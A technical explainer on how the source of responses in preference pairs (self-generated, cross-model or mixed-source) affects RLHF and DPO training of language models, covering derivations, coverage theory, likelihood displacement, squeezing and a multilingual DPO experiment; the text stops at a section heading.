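# Self-generated and cross-model preference data in language model training

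## Preference pairs and the models that write them

Developers first train a chat model to predict text over a very large corpus, then adjust its behaviour in later stages with far smaller sets of examples. In one of these later stages, preference training, each example is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better, and the training is meant to shift the model towards the better one. Language models now write most of these responses, so a developer has to choose which model to use. It can be the model in training or another model, which may be smaller, larger, or from a different family. Experiments that compare these options have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers use the same few terms for rather different set-ups.

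In a widely used version of the UltraFeedback dataset, one preference pair has the prompt "Which animal has two hands, a hyrax or a dog?" The chosen response opens with "Neither a hyrax nor a dog has hands" and then describes their legs and paws. The rejected response thanks the user, offers to help, and warns that the question "may not be factually coherent" before explaining what a hyrax is. The chosen response scores 9 out of 10 and the rejected one 8, so a rejected response can still be good. The difference in quality between the two responses in a pair is called the quality delta. According to the dataset's scores, it can be zero, as with two responses to a question about drawing every day that both score 8.5, though one is still labeled "chosen".

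The trained model is the model whose weights change during preference training. A generator is a model that wrote one of the responses in a pair. The labeller is the person, model or fixed rule that determines which response counts as chosen.

### From comparisons to a training loss

The standard recipe has three steps, and OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), laid them out in the form that later work copied. The first is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT: contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. In symbols, SFT minimises

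$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, θ the model's weights, and π_θ(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model, given *x*, produces exactly *y*. The 𝔼 stands for an average over the data.

In the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Its loss is

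$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here *D* is the set of comparisons, *y_w* is the chosen response, *y_l* is the rejected one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the difference between two rewards determines the odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. Most of the responses that OpenAI's contractors ranked came from its own SFT models, and some from models further along in training.

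The third step is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the weights move so as to

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, usually the SFT checkpoint from which this step starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has drifted from that copy, as the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over responses that the trained model writes. The number β sets how strongly drift is penalised. Without the penalty, the model tends to over-optimise, producing responses that score well with the reward model but aren't useful to people.

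Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on training from human feedback, goes through the algebra slowly. The best possible model is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by its reward:

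$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

*Z*(*x*) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt *x* add up to one. Nobody can compute it, since it sums over every possible response. But turn the equation round and the reward becomes β log(π\*/π_ref) plus β log *Z*(*x*), and because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the *Z* terms cancel. Put the trained model in the place of π\* and the result is the DPO loss:

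$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here ρ(*y*) is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and log ρ(*y*) is called the log ratio. Each response's log ratio, multiplied by β, is its implicit reward. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowered that of the rejected one by 10, the implicit rewards are 1 and −1. σ(2) is about 0.88, so the loss on that pair is about 0.13. Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, whoever wrote the responses.

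The generator does not appear in the loss and affects training only through *D*, which determines which responses the update pushes up and which it pushes down.

### Who writes and who labels

To build a preference pair, researchers select a source for the chosen response, a source for the rejected one, and a labeller. They often make these three decisions together and give the combination a single name. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates generation from labelling more carefully than most papers, and several of the recipes below come from it.

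| Type of pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | Labeller | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | trained model | trained model | reward model | "Self+RM" in Wang and colleagues |
| Cross-model, one generator | a 7B Alpaca model | the same Alpaca model | people | BeaverTails, a safety dataset |
| Cross-model, two generators | GPT-4 | LLaMA-13B | rule: GPT-4 wins | Intel's orca_dpo_pairs |
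| Mixed-source | GPT-4o | trained model | rule: GPT-4o wins | "GPT-4o+Self" in Wang and colleagues |
| Pool of many | any of 17 models | any of 17 models | GPT-4 scores | UltraFeedback |

(7B means seven billion weights.)

The type of a pair depends on the trained model as well as the dataset. BeaverTails is cross-model data for nearly every model, but it would be self-generated for the Alpaca model that wrote its responses. Wang and colleagues built a pool of responses from six models of similar size, including the trained model, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst response to each prompt. A pair from that pool may be self-generated, mixed-source or cross-model, depending on which models wrote the two responses.

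The self-generated and mixed-source rows differ in several ways. A developer who moves from the self-generated recipe to GPT-4o+Self replaces the trained model's chosen response with a foreign one, which is probably also better. Each pair then has two authors with different styles instead of one, and a rule replaces the reward model as the labeller. Any of these changes could explain why the resulting model is better or worse. Wang and colleagues also ran a variant with the same two writers and a reward model as the labeller, which at least removes the rule as a possible cause. Comparing BeaverTails with the Intel dataset is useful for a similar reason, because both are foreign to most trained models but only the Intel dataset pairs responses from different sources.

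UltraFeedback turns up throughout this literature, so its construction is worth knowing. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ran from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Bard through ten LLaMA-based models to smaller or older ones such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. That made 255,864 responses. GPT-4 then scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, looking at all four responses to a prompt together. (GPT-4 was therefore also marking its own work, wherever the draw had included it.)

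If one family of models always wrote the better response, a model trained on the data could learn that family's style instead of what makes a response better. Cui and colleagues therefore included several sizes of model from the same family in the pool, so that one style would appear at several levels of quality. This weakens the link between style and quality across the dataset, but the two responses in any single pair still come from different models and so still differ in style.

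DPO requires preference pairs, so most developers who want to run it use a binarised version of the dataset, which keeps one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt. One such version has columns for the prompt, the two responses and their scores, but none for the models that wrote the responses. Developers who train on it can't tell from the file alone which of the 17 generators wrote each response.

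Binarising is also a labelling decision. *Helpful or Safe?*, a paper on this version of UltraFeedback, points out that reducing four scores to a single verdict forces a choice whenever helpfulness and safety conflict. The choice of score affects results even when the responses stay the same. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13B model with DPO on UltraFeedback twice, ranking responses once by GPT-4's single overall score and once by the average of its four separate scores. The average benchmark result was 60.3 with the overall score and 61.0 with the average of the four. The gap is small, but the whole gain over the SFT model was only about four points.

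### The meanings of "on-policy"

In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is what chooses the actions, here the language model. Data is on-policy if the model being trained produced it and off-policy if something else did, but "on-policy" has at least four meanings in work on preference data.

The strictest definition of "on-policy" requires samples from the model's current weights. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, so it classifies ordinary DPO on a stored dataset as off-policy, even if the data are the model's own outputs from earlier in training. PPO roughly meets the definition because it keeps generating samples as the weights change. DPO can come close if the developer periodically stops to collect new pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes on-policy DPO this way, with samples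 drawn from intermediate versions of the model.

In a looser sense, on-policy data includes responses that the starting checkpoint generated once, before preference training began. These responses match the model at the first update and match it less closely after each later update. How much this mismatch matters depends on how far training moves the model, which in DPO depends partly on β.

Work on Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models, uses "on-policy" even more loosely. Lambert describes on-policy data as "some completions from the model you are tuning". In the Tülu 3 data, that meant mixed-source pairs, with one response from the SFT checkpoint and the other from a different model. A reader who takes "on-policy" to mean self-generated will misread what the Tülu 3 experiments compared.

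The fourth meaning of "on-policy" does not depend on which model wrote the response. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for models that answer questions about images, defines a response as on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds some small constant ε. Another model's response can therefore qualify if the reference model might plausibly have written it. This is sensible, since DPO presumably depends on a response's probability under the model rather than on its source. But the threshold is awkward to apply literally. A 300-token response in which every token had a probability of one half has a total probability of around 10⁻⁹⁰, and an ε low enough to admit it will also admit plenty of shorter text from other sources.

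Zhang and colleagues also call their own pairs on-policy "by definition", because the reference model generates both responses. But the model writes one kind of chosen response when given an enhanced image and a specially designed prompt, and training then teaches it to prefer that response when given the original image. Because the inputs differ, the model might seldom give that response to the original question, even with the same weights.

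From here on, a response is "on-policy" if the model being trained wrote it, either with its current weights or at the checkpoint where preference training began. Where the difference matters, "fresh" refers to samples from the current weights. A "mixed-source" pair has only one on-policy response.

### Fresh samples or a shared dataset

Rafailov and colleagues described a DPO procedure that starts by sampling both responses from the reference model and collecting preferences between them. They noted that people would rather reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote the public data is unavailable, they suggested first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

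People prefer to reuse responses because generating new ones is slow. A language model writes a response one token at a time, but it can compute the probability of a stored response in a single pass. Ivison and colleagues count the need to generate during training, "which is usually slow", among the drawbacks of PPO that DPO avoids. Self-generated pairs bring back some of that generation for every new model. Wang and colleagues trained six models, using 10,000 prompts for each preference dataset. Their self-generated recipe needs several responses per prompt from each of the six models and a reward model to score them all, while one set of GPT-4o responses can supply the chosen half of the pairs for all six. New responses also need new labels. Human labelling soon becomes too expensive, so a reward model or a judge model usually labels self-generated data, and any errors it makes end up in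 the labels.

Developers have chosen different compromises. According to Lambert, Liquid AI trained its LFM2 models in 2025 with a form of DPO on "semi-online" data, while the Olmo 3 recipe, released the same year, used pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a very small one wrote the rejected one. Neither response in these pairs came from Olmo, and another developer could train a different model on the same pairs without generating new responses.

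## How the source of a response enters the training update

The generator affects DPO only through the comparisons in the data, and under ideal conditions even the choice of comparisons does not change the final model.

If labellers prefer the first of two responses to a prompt 73% of the time, the DPO loss averaged over many copies of this pair is lowest when the implicit reward of the first response exceeds that of the second by 1, because σ(1) is about 0.73. A generator that produced this pair ten times as often would give it ten times the weight in the total loss, but the best reward difference would still be 1. Each pair in the data determines one such difference. If the pairs link all the responses the model could give, they determine every difference, and only one model fits them, the π\* of the closed-form solution. Two very different generators would then lead to the same trained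 model.

The argument holds only with unlimited data, a network flexible enough to fit every preference at once, pairs that cover every possible response, and labels that depend only on the text. A rule such as "GPT-4 wins" breaks the last condition. GPT-4 then wins every time, so no finite difference in reward is large enough to fit the labels. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that the main preference-training methods share one optimum in theory, but reaching it would take full data coverage and infinite computation.

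Preference data covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^1,350 possible responses of 300 tokens, and the binarised UltraFeedback dataset has two for each prompt.

### Coverage

The standard result on coverage comes from Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*. They call coverage "global" if some constant *C* limits how much more likely any model could make a response than the data's generator does:

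$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} \;\le\; C \qquad \text{for every model } \pi$$

Here μ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the generator writes *y* given *x*. In the main theorems, the generator is the reference model, so the pairs are self-generated.

DPO can provably fail without global coverage. In one example, there are three possible responses, and the reference model writes only the first two. Suppose DPO learns the rewards of those two almost perfectly, but sets each too low by 0.01. With β at 0.1, the trained model gives each of them e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of its ideal probability. The missing 9.5% goes to the third response, which no labeller has seen. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, because that model gave the third response no probability. Smaller errors would move less probability to the third response, but the divergence would stay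 infinite.

With global coverage, DPO falls short of the best achievable objective by at most the order of *C*√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on responses from the reference model. A real language model gives every response some probability, so *C* is finite, but it is at least one divided by the smallest of those probabilities. If some response has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰, *C* is at least 10⁹⁰ and the bound is too loose to be useful.

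Song and colleagues prove a similar bound for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Its constant is smaller because it only has to hold for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. PPO can stay within that limit because it measures the penalty on the trained model's own samples, where a leak would show up. The proof assumes that the reward model's outputs are bounded, and the constant can still be very large.

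Reinforcement learning has the advantage in this comparison because it draws fresh samples during training. Both methods learn from pairs that the reference model wrote, and DPO still needs the stronger condition, so the result is not a case for self-generated pairs. Song and colleagues tested the role of fresh samples with a hybrid method, HyPO, which keeps the stored pairs and the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled samples. On a summarisation task with a 2.8B model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, plain DPO lowered its score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. Since both methods used the same preference pairs, the gains must come from the added penalty.

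Theorists have since looked for ways to weaken the coverage condition, such as letting the data change along with the model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses how many samples DPO needs when the pairs come from the model being trained. It contrasts this with XPO, a 2025 variant of DPO that explores new responses. XPO's guarantee depends on the best coverage any data distribution could offer rather than the possibly poor coverage of a fixed reference model.

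Another way is pessimism, which discounts rewards where the data are thin. A pessimistic method can do about as well as any model whose responses the data cover well, even if the data miss much else. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) write in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that earlier pessimistic methods assumed the data came from the reference model or another known distribution. UltraFeedback doesn't meet that assumption, because GPT-4 wrote some of the responses and outsiders can't compute the probabilities GPT-4 gave them. Barla and colleagues instead train several models on separate parts of the data, then give a response high probability only if all of them do. Their proof doesn't require knowing where the data came from, but it covers only a simplified setting with finite lists of prompts and responses.

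### What one pair does

Coverage theory concerns the model at the end of training. The effect of a single pair depends on the gradient of the DPO loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

where Δ, the margin, is the log ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The factor in front of the brackets is a weight. It equals β/2 for every pair at the start, when Δ is zero, and shrinks as the margin grows. The brackets set the direction of the update, and this is where the generator's influence comes in.

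The simplest model to try this on has a separate adjustable score, or logit, *z* for every whole response, and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi_i}{\partial z_j} = \mathbb{1}[i=j] - \pi_j$$

The symbol 𝟙[*i*=*j*] equals 1 when *i* and *j* are the same response and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the derivative for the rejected response from the one for the chosen response cancels the two π_j terms:

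$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\big(\log \pi_w - \log \pi_l\big) = \mathbb{1}[j=w] - \mathbb{1}[j=l]$$

Each update raises the logit of the chosen response, lowers that of the rejected response by the same amount, and leaves every other logit unchanged. The size of the update doesn't depend on how likely either response is.

The effect of an update on behaviour depends heavily on the source of the responses. Suppose a model answers a prompt with A 60% of the time and B 39.9% of the time, while C and D, which are typical of some other model, have probabilities of 0.09% and 0.01%. The table shows the result of raising the chosen response's logit by 1 and lowering the rejected response's logit by 1, starting from the same model each time.

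| Training pair | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| B preferred to A | 0.169 | 0.830 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| C preferred to D | 0.599 | 0.398 | 0.0024 | 0.00004 |
| C preferred to A | 0.355 | 0.641 | 0.0039 | 0.0002 |
| A preferred to D | 0.803 | 0.196 | 0.0004 | 0.00002 |

Training the model to prefer B to A changes its usual response, while training it to prefer C to D moves no probability by more than 0.002, which is too little for a user to notice. Yet in both cases the margin grows by 2 and, with β at 0.1, the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.60. A developer who watched only the loss would think the two pairs had worked equally well.

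The last two rows are mixed-source pairs, and training on either one has a large effect on B, which is in neither pair. When training favours the foreign C over the model's own A, C stays rare and nearly all the probability that A loses goes to B. Whether that is an improvement depends on B, which the labeller never compared with anything. When training favours A over the foreign D, A becomes more dominant, and the probability it gains comes mostly from B.

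### Shared parameters

In this simple model, a pair written entirely by other models has almost no effect on typical behaviour. But in a real network, the same weights produce every response, so an update that makes C more likely than D also changes the probabilities of A and B. Cross-model pairs can affect what the model usually says only through these shared weights.

Suppose the logit of a response is a weighted sum of its features, and three equally likely responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The data contain only the first two, with the second preferred. An update moves the weights in the direction of the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, which is (−½, ½). Adding this vector to the weights lowers the first logit by ½, leaves the second unchanged, and raises the third by ½. The probabilities go from one third each to 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. Only the third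 response, which was not in the data, becomes more likely, while the chosen response becomes slightly less likely.

This is good if the second feature measures something like accuracy, because the third response has the most of it. Song and colleagues use the same three responses to argue that DPO can find a good answer that nobody labelled. (The reward weights they print, 10 and 1, make the first response the best, so the example only works with the weights swapped.) They also ran a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, in which the pairs covered 50 responses but not the best one. Training made the preferred responses in the data less likely and the unseen best response more likely. But if the third response in the example is terrible, the update still promotes it, because the data contain no information about its quality.

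In a second simulation, each of 500 responses had its own parameter, and the average probability of the unseen half rose during training whether those responses were good or bad. The DPO loss allows this because lowering the logits of all the seen responses equally shifts probability to the unseen ones without changing any comparison in the loss. But plain gradient steps from a uniform start wouldn't cause the rise, since they keep the sum of the seen responses' logits fixed. Some other feature of the set-up, perhaps the optimiser or the starting point, presumably plays a part.

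For a full network, Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the effect of one DPO update on any other response as a product of terms. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid\chi_o) \;\approx\; -\,\eta\, A(\chi_o)\Big[K(\chi_o,\chi_w)\,G_w - K(\chi_o,\chi_l)\,G_l\Big]$$

Each χ is a prompt and a response, χ_o is the case being observed, and η is the learning rate. *G_w* and *G_l* are the gaps between the model's predictions and the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, scaled by the DPO weight. *A* converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. *K* measures how similar two cases are to the network, so it determines how far training on one carries over to the other.

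A cross-model pair can thus change typical behaviour a lot if *K* links its responses to the ones the model usually gives. Responses that are similar under *K* may not seem similar to a reader. In their fine-tuning experiments, Ren and Sutherland found that all responses from ChatGPT were close to one another in the network, however much they differed in meaning. Training on one raised the probability of the others, which suggests that style is part of what carries over from another model's text.

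### When both responses become less likely

In the two-feature example, the update reduced the loss but also made the chosen response less likely. This often happens in real DPO training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, defining it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. DPO rewards only the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability drops faster.

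Razin and colleagues tracked where the lost probability goes in a very small experiment. They gave a model a statement, asked whether it agreed, and ran DPO on that one prompt with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They call this kind of displacement catastrophic. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lower-case "yes" took its place, which they call benign displacement.

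Their explanation is the two-feature example on a larger scale. A language model computes the logit of each token as the inner product of a hidden state *h*, which summarises the text so far, and a vector *W* that belongs to the token. Training on "No" over "Never" pushes the hidden state along *W*_No − *W*_Never, and the logit of any other token *z* changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}\rangle$$

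"No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so the subtraction removes most of what they share, presumably including the negation. The remaining vector can point towards "Yes".

For longer responses, the hidden states along the way matter as well. Razin and colleagues derived a score from them, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^{w}_k,\; \sum_{k} h^{l}_{k}\Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k h^{w}_k\Big\|^2$$

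The sums run over the model's hidden states as it processes the chosen response (*w*) and the rejected one (*l*). A high score means that this particular model represents the two responses similarly. To test the score, three models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the scores in a set, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the sets with the lowest scores it rose. Edit distance, a simple measure of how much two texts differ, did not predict the fall.

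### Squeezing

Ren and Sutherland attribute the lost probability to the downward push on the rejected response. The problem doesn't appear in the table above, where preferring C to D left A and B almost untouched, because that simple model treats a response as a single choice. A language model chooses one token at a time. After the first token where the two responses differ, it predicts their next tokens from different contexts, with a separate softmax for each. The π_j terms that cancelled in the simple model no longer cancel, and the update pushes the rejected token down with no upward push on a preferred token in the same softmax to balance it.

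The same four numbers can stand for the probabilities of single tokens. Pushing D down on its own, with a step of size 1, lowers its logit by 0.9999 and raises each of the other logits by that token's own probability, so A's rises by 0.6, B's by 0.399 and C's hardly at all. The new probabilities are 0.647 for A, 0.352 for B and 0.0005 for C. Pushing down D, which was already very unlikely, has raised A's probability and lowered all the others, which is called the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland prove for a single softmax that the token pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains. The rest usually lose probability too, especially when the distribution has a sharp peak and the rejected token was already unlikely.

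An unlikely token's logit also changes more. The size of the change is one minus the token's probability, which is 0.9999 for D but would be only 0.4 for A. Responses from another model tend to contain more tokens that are unlikely under the trained model. Ren and Sutherland therefore expect squeezing to be worse with off-policy pairs, and offer this as a reason on-policy DPO often does better.

Experiments tested for the effect in models of up to 2.8B parameters, trained on stored pairs from UltraFeedback and from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between assistant replies. The log-probability of the model's most likely next token, summed over every position in a chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while almost every other response tracked became less likely. These results fit the theory well, but the experiments used only stored pairs, so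 the advantage of on-policy pairs remains an inference from the analysis.

Two later papers examine the downward push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected half of the gradient can stay large. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the two halves of the DPO gradient separately. On prompts like those in training, most of the model's change came from the chosen half, and the rejected half had no clear effect on the final result. Later in training, the rejected half did affect the model's behavior on other kinds of prompts.

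If unlikely rejected responses cause the problem, making them more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tried this by first running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses. The resulting model was slightly worse than the baseline before DPO, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT, but after four passes of DPO it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. The method makes responses from other sources more likely under the model without generating new ones. The original DPO paper makes a similar suggestion, which is to fine-tune on the chosen responses.

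Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found extra SFT less effective. On Anthropic-HH, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9 and that of rejected responses by 26.4 in Pythia-410M, a small open model. A drop of 11.9 makes a whole response about 150,000 times less likely, though in a 100-token response each token becomes only about 11% less likely on average. With the extra SFT, the log-probability of chosen responses still fell by 12.2, although unrelated responses were somewhat less affected.

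Mouiche and Bahi's fix multiplies the log ratio of the rejected response by a gate between 0 and 1. In one version, the gate closes as the average probability of the response's tokens falls below about 0.1, so the downward push fades once the response is unlikely. The chosen responses in Pythia-410M then rose by 1.2 instead of falling. They also rose in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. This supports the squeezing account, but the gate also slows the growth of the margin, which keeps the DPO weight high and so prolongs the upward push on the chosen response. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from each effect. Judges also preferred the gated models' outputs, by 52% to 68.7%, but on only 30 prompts.

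Squeezing is far from universal. When Mouiche and Bahi ran standard DPO on Anthropic-HH, the chosen responses became less likely, with a drop of 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of the same size. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses became more likely. Neither model generated the responses in either dataset, so training on responses from another source isn't enough to cause squeezing.

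Self-generated pairs do not prevent displacement either. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set and marked refusals as better than non-refusals. They then ran DPO to make the model refuse more often, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate for Gemma-2B-IT, trained the same way on its own responses, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to raise that of a similar one, and probability shifted to compliant answers.

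Pairs written by a variety of other models and labelled by people caused no such drop, but the change of generator may not be the reason, since the labels changed as well. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of self-generated pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate also went up. The result depended on how distinct the two responses were. Similarity is a particular danger for self-generated pairs, because a model sampled twice will often say nearly the same thing. Squeezing is a greater danger for rejected responses that the model did not generate. A developer who switches from one source to the other may therefore be swapping one cause of displacement for another.

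### Responses the reference model would almost never write

Zhang and colleagues make a more drastic argument against foreign data in the P²-DPO paper. They conclude that when the reference model gives a chosen response a probability close to zero, the implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), goes to infinity because that probability is the denominator. The weight on the pair would then go to zero, and the model would learn nothing from the most informative examples.

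Zhang and colleagues' argument holds π_θ fixed while π_ref shrinks. In ordinary DPO the two models start out identical, so the log ratio is zero however unlikely the response. A chosen response with a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰ therefore starts with the same weight, β/2, as one the model often writes. The rest of the gradient doesn't vanish either, since it is larger for unlikely tokens. They also argue, correctly, that the KL penalty makes it impossible to learn a response to which the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero, but a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero.

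The argument still holds in a weaker form, because the penalty does discourage responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Suppose a foreign response is 10³⁰ times less likely under that model than its usual answer, which is quite possible for a text of a few hundred tokens. According to the closed-form solution, the ideal model gives the two equal probability only if labellers prefer the foreign response by odds of (10³⁰)^β to 1. Those odds are 1,000 to 1 when β is 0.1, but only about 2 to 1 when β is 0.01. The choice of β therefore largely determines how far DPO should move the model towards text it would not have written.

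The gradient can also fade before the response becomes common. If training makes the foreign response 10²⁰ times more likely and leaves the rejected response's probability unchanged, the difference in implicit reward is 4.6 with β at 0.1, and the weight on the pair drops to 2% of its starting value. The foreign response is still about 10¹⁰ times less likely than the usual answer, if that answer's probability hasn't changed, so the model will almost never generate it.

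The original argument does apply when the trained model and the reference model differ from the start. If a developer runs SFT on the chosen responses but keeps the older checkpoint as the reference model, those responses begin with a high implicit reward, so the weight on their pairs can be small from the first step.

By sampling fresh responses during training, a model can learn to produce responses that were unlikely at first. It learns from the best of what it currently writes, which makes slightly better responses common enough to sample in the next round. Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling helps most when the highest-reward responses are unlikely under the reference model, and that offline training can work well when they are already likely. This gradual improvement requires that the model sometimes write the intermediate responses and that the labeller can tell they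 are better.

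## Experiments that change only which model writes the responses

The most direct way to measure the generator's effect is to run one pipeline twice with the same prompts, trained model, labeller and loss, changing only the model that writes the responses. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) ran nearly this test on EuroLLM-9B, a chat model for European languages. They mainly wanted to know whether preference training on a model's own responses works outside English.

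One experiment started with 20,000 English prompts, machine-translated into six other languages. EuroLLM wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the rejected one was the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt. A second run followed the same procedure with responses from aya-3B, a multilingual model a third of EuroLLM's size.

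The table shows how DPO on each set of pairs changed EuroLLM's score on EuroEval, here 32 tests of reading, knowledge and language understanding. The "separate" columns give results from a separate training run for each language, and the "joint" columns give results from one run covering all seven languages.

| Language | Starting score | Own pairs, separate | aya-3B pairs, separate | Own pairs, joint | aya-3B pairs, joint |
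|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | 47.4 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | 56.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | 51.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | 52.2 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | 54.3 | +3.6 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 68.0 | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Average | 56.5 | +0.67 | +0.09 | +0.43 | +0.20 |

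Training on EuroLLM's own pairs gave better results in five of the seven languages in each setting, but the gaps are small and a few tests account for much of them. In the separate runs, the Italian gain comes almost entirely from one knowledge test, where the score rose from 52.6 to 62.0. Without Italian, both sets of pairs average +0.18. In the joint run, however, leaving out Italian widens the gap to 0.72 against 0.25.

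The Danish result in favour of aya-3B also depends on a single test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. EuroLLM's score on this test rose from 45.0 to 56.0 with aya's pairs, but it rose to 56.3 when EuroLLM trained only on its own English pairs, so the gain probably has little to do with aya. On the other six Danish tests, the average gain in the joint run was 0.9 with EuroLLM's own pairs and 0.1 with aya's.

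The most consistent difference is in the six tests that ask questions about a passage. EuroLLM's own pairs raised all six scores in both settings, by 1.8 points on average, while aya's pairs changed no score by more than 0.6 points and lowered the average slightly. These tests measure how much the model's answer overlaps with a short reference answer, so part of the gain could come from changes in the length or format of the answers.

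### Provenance or quality

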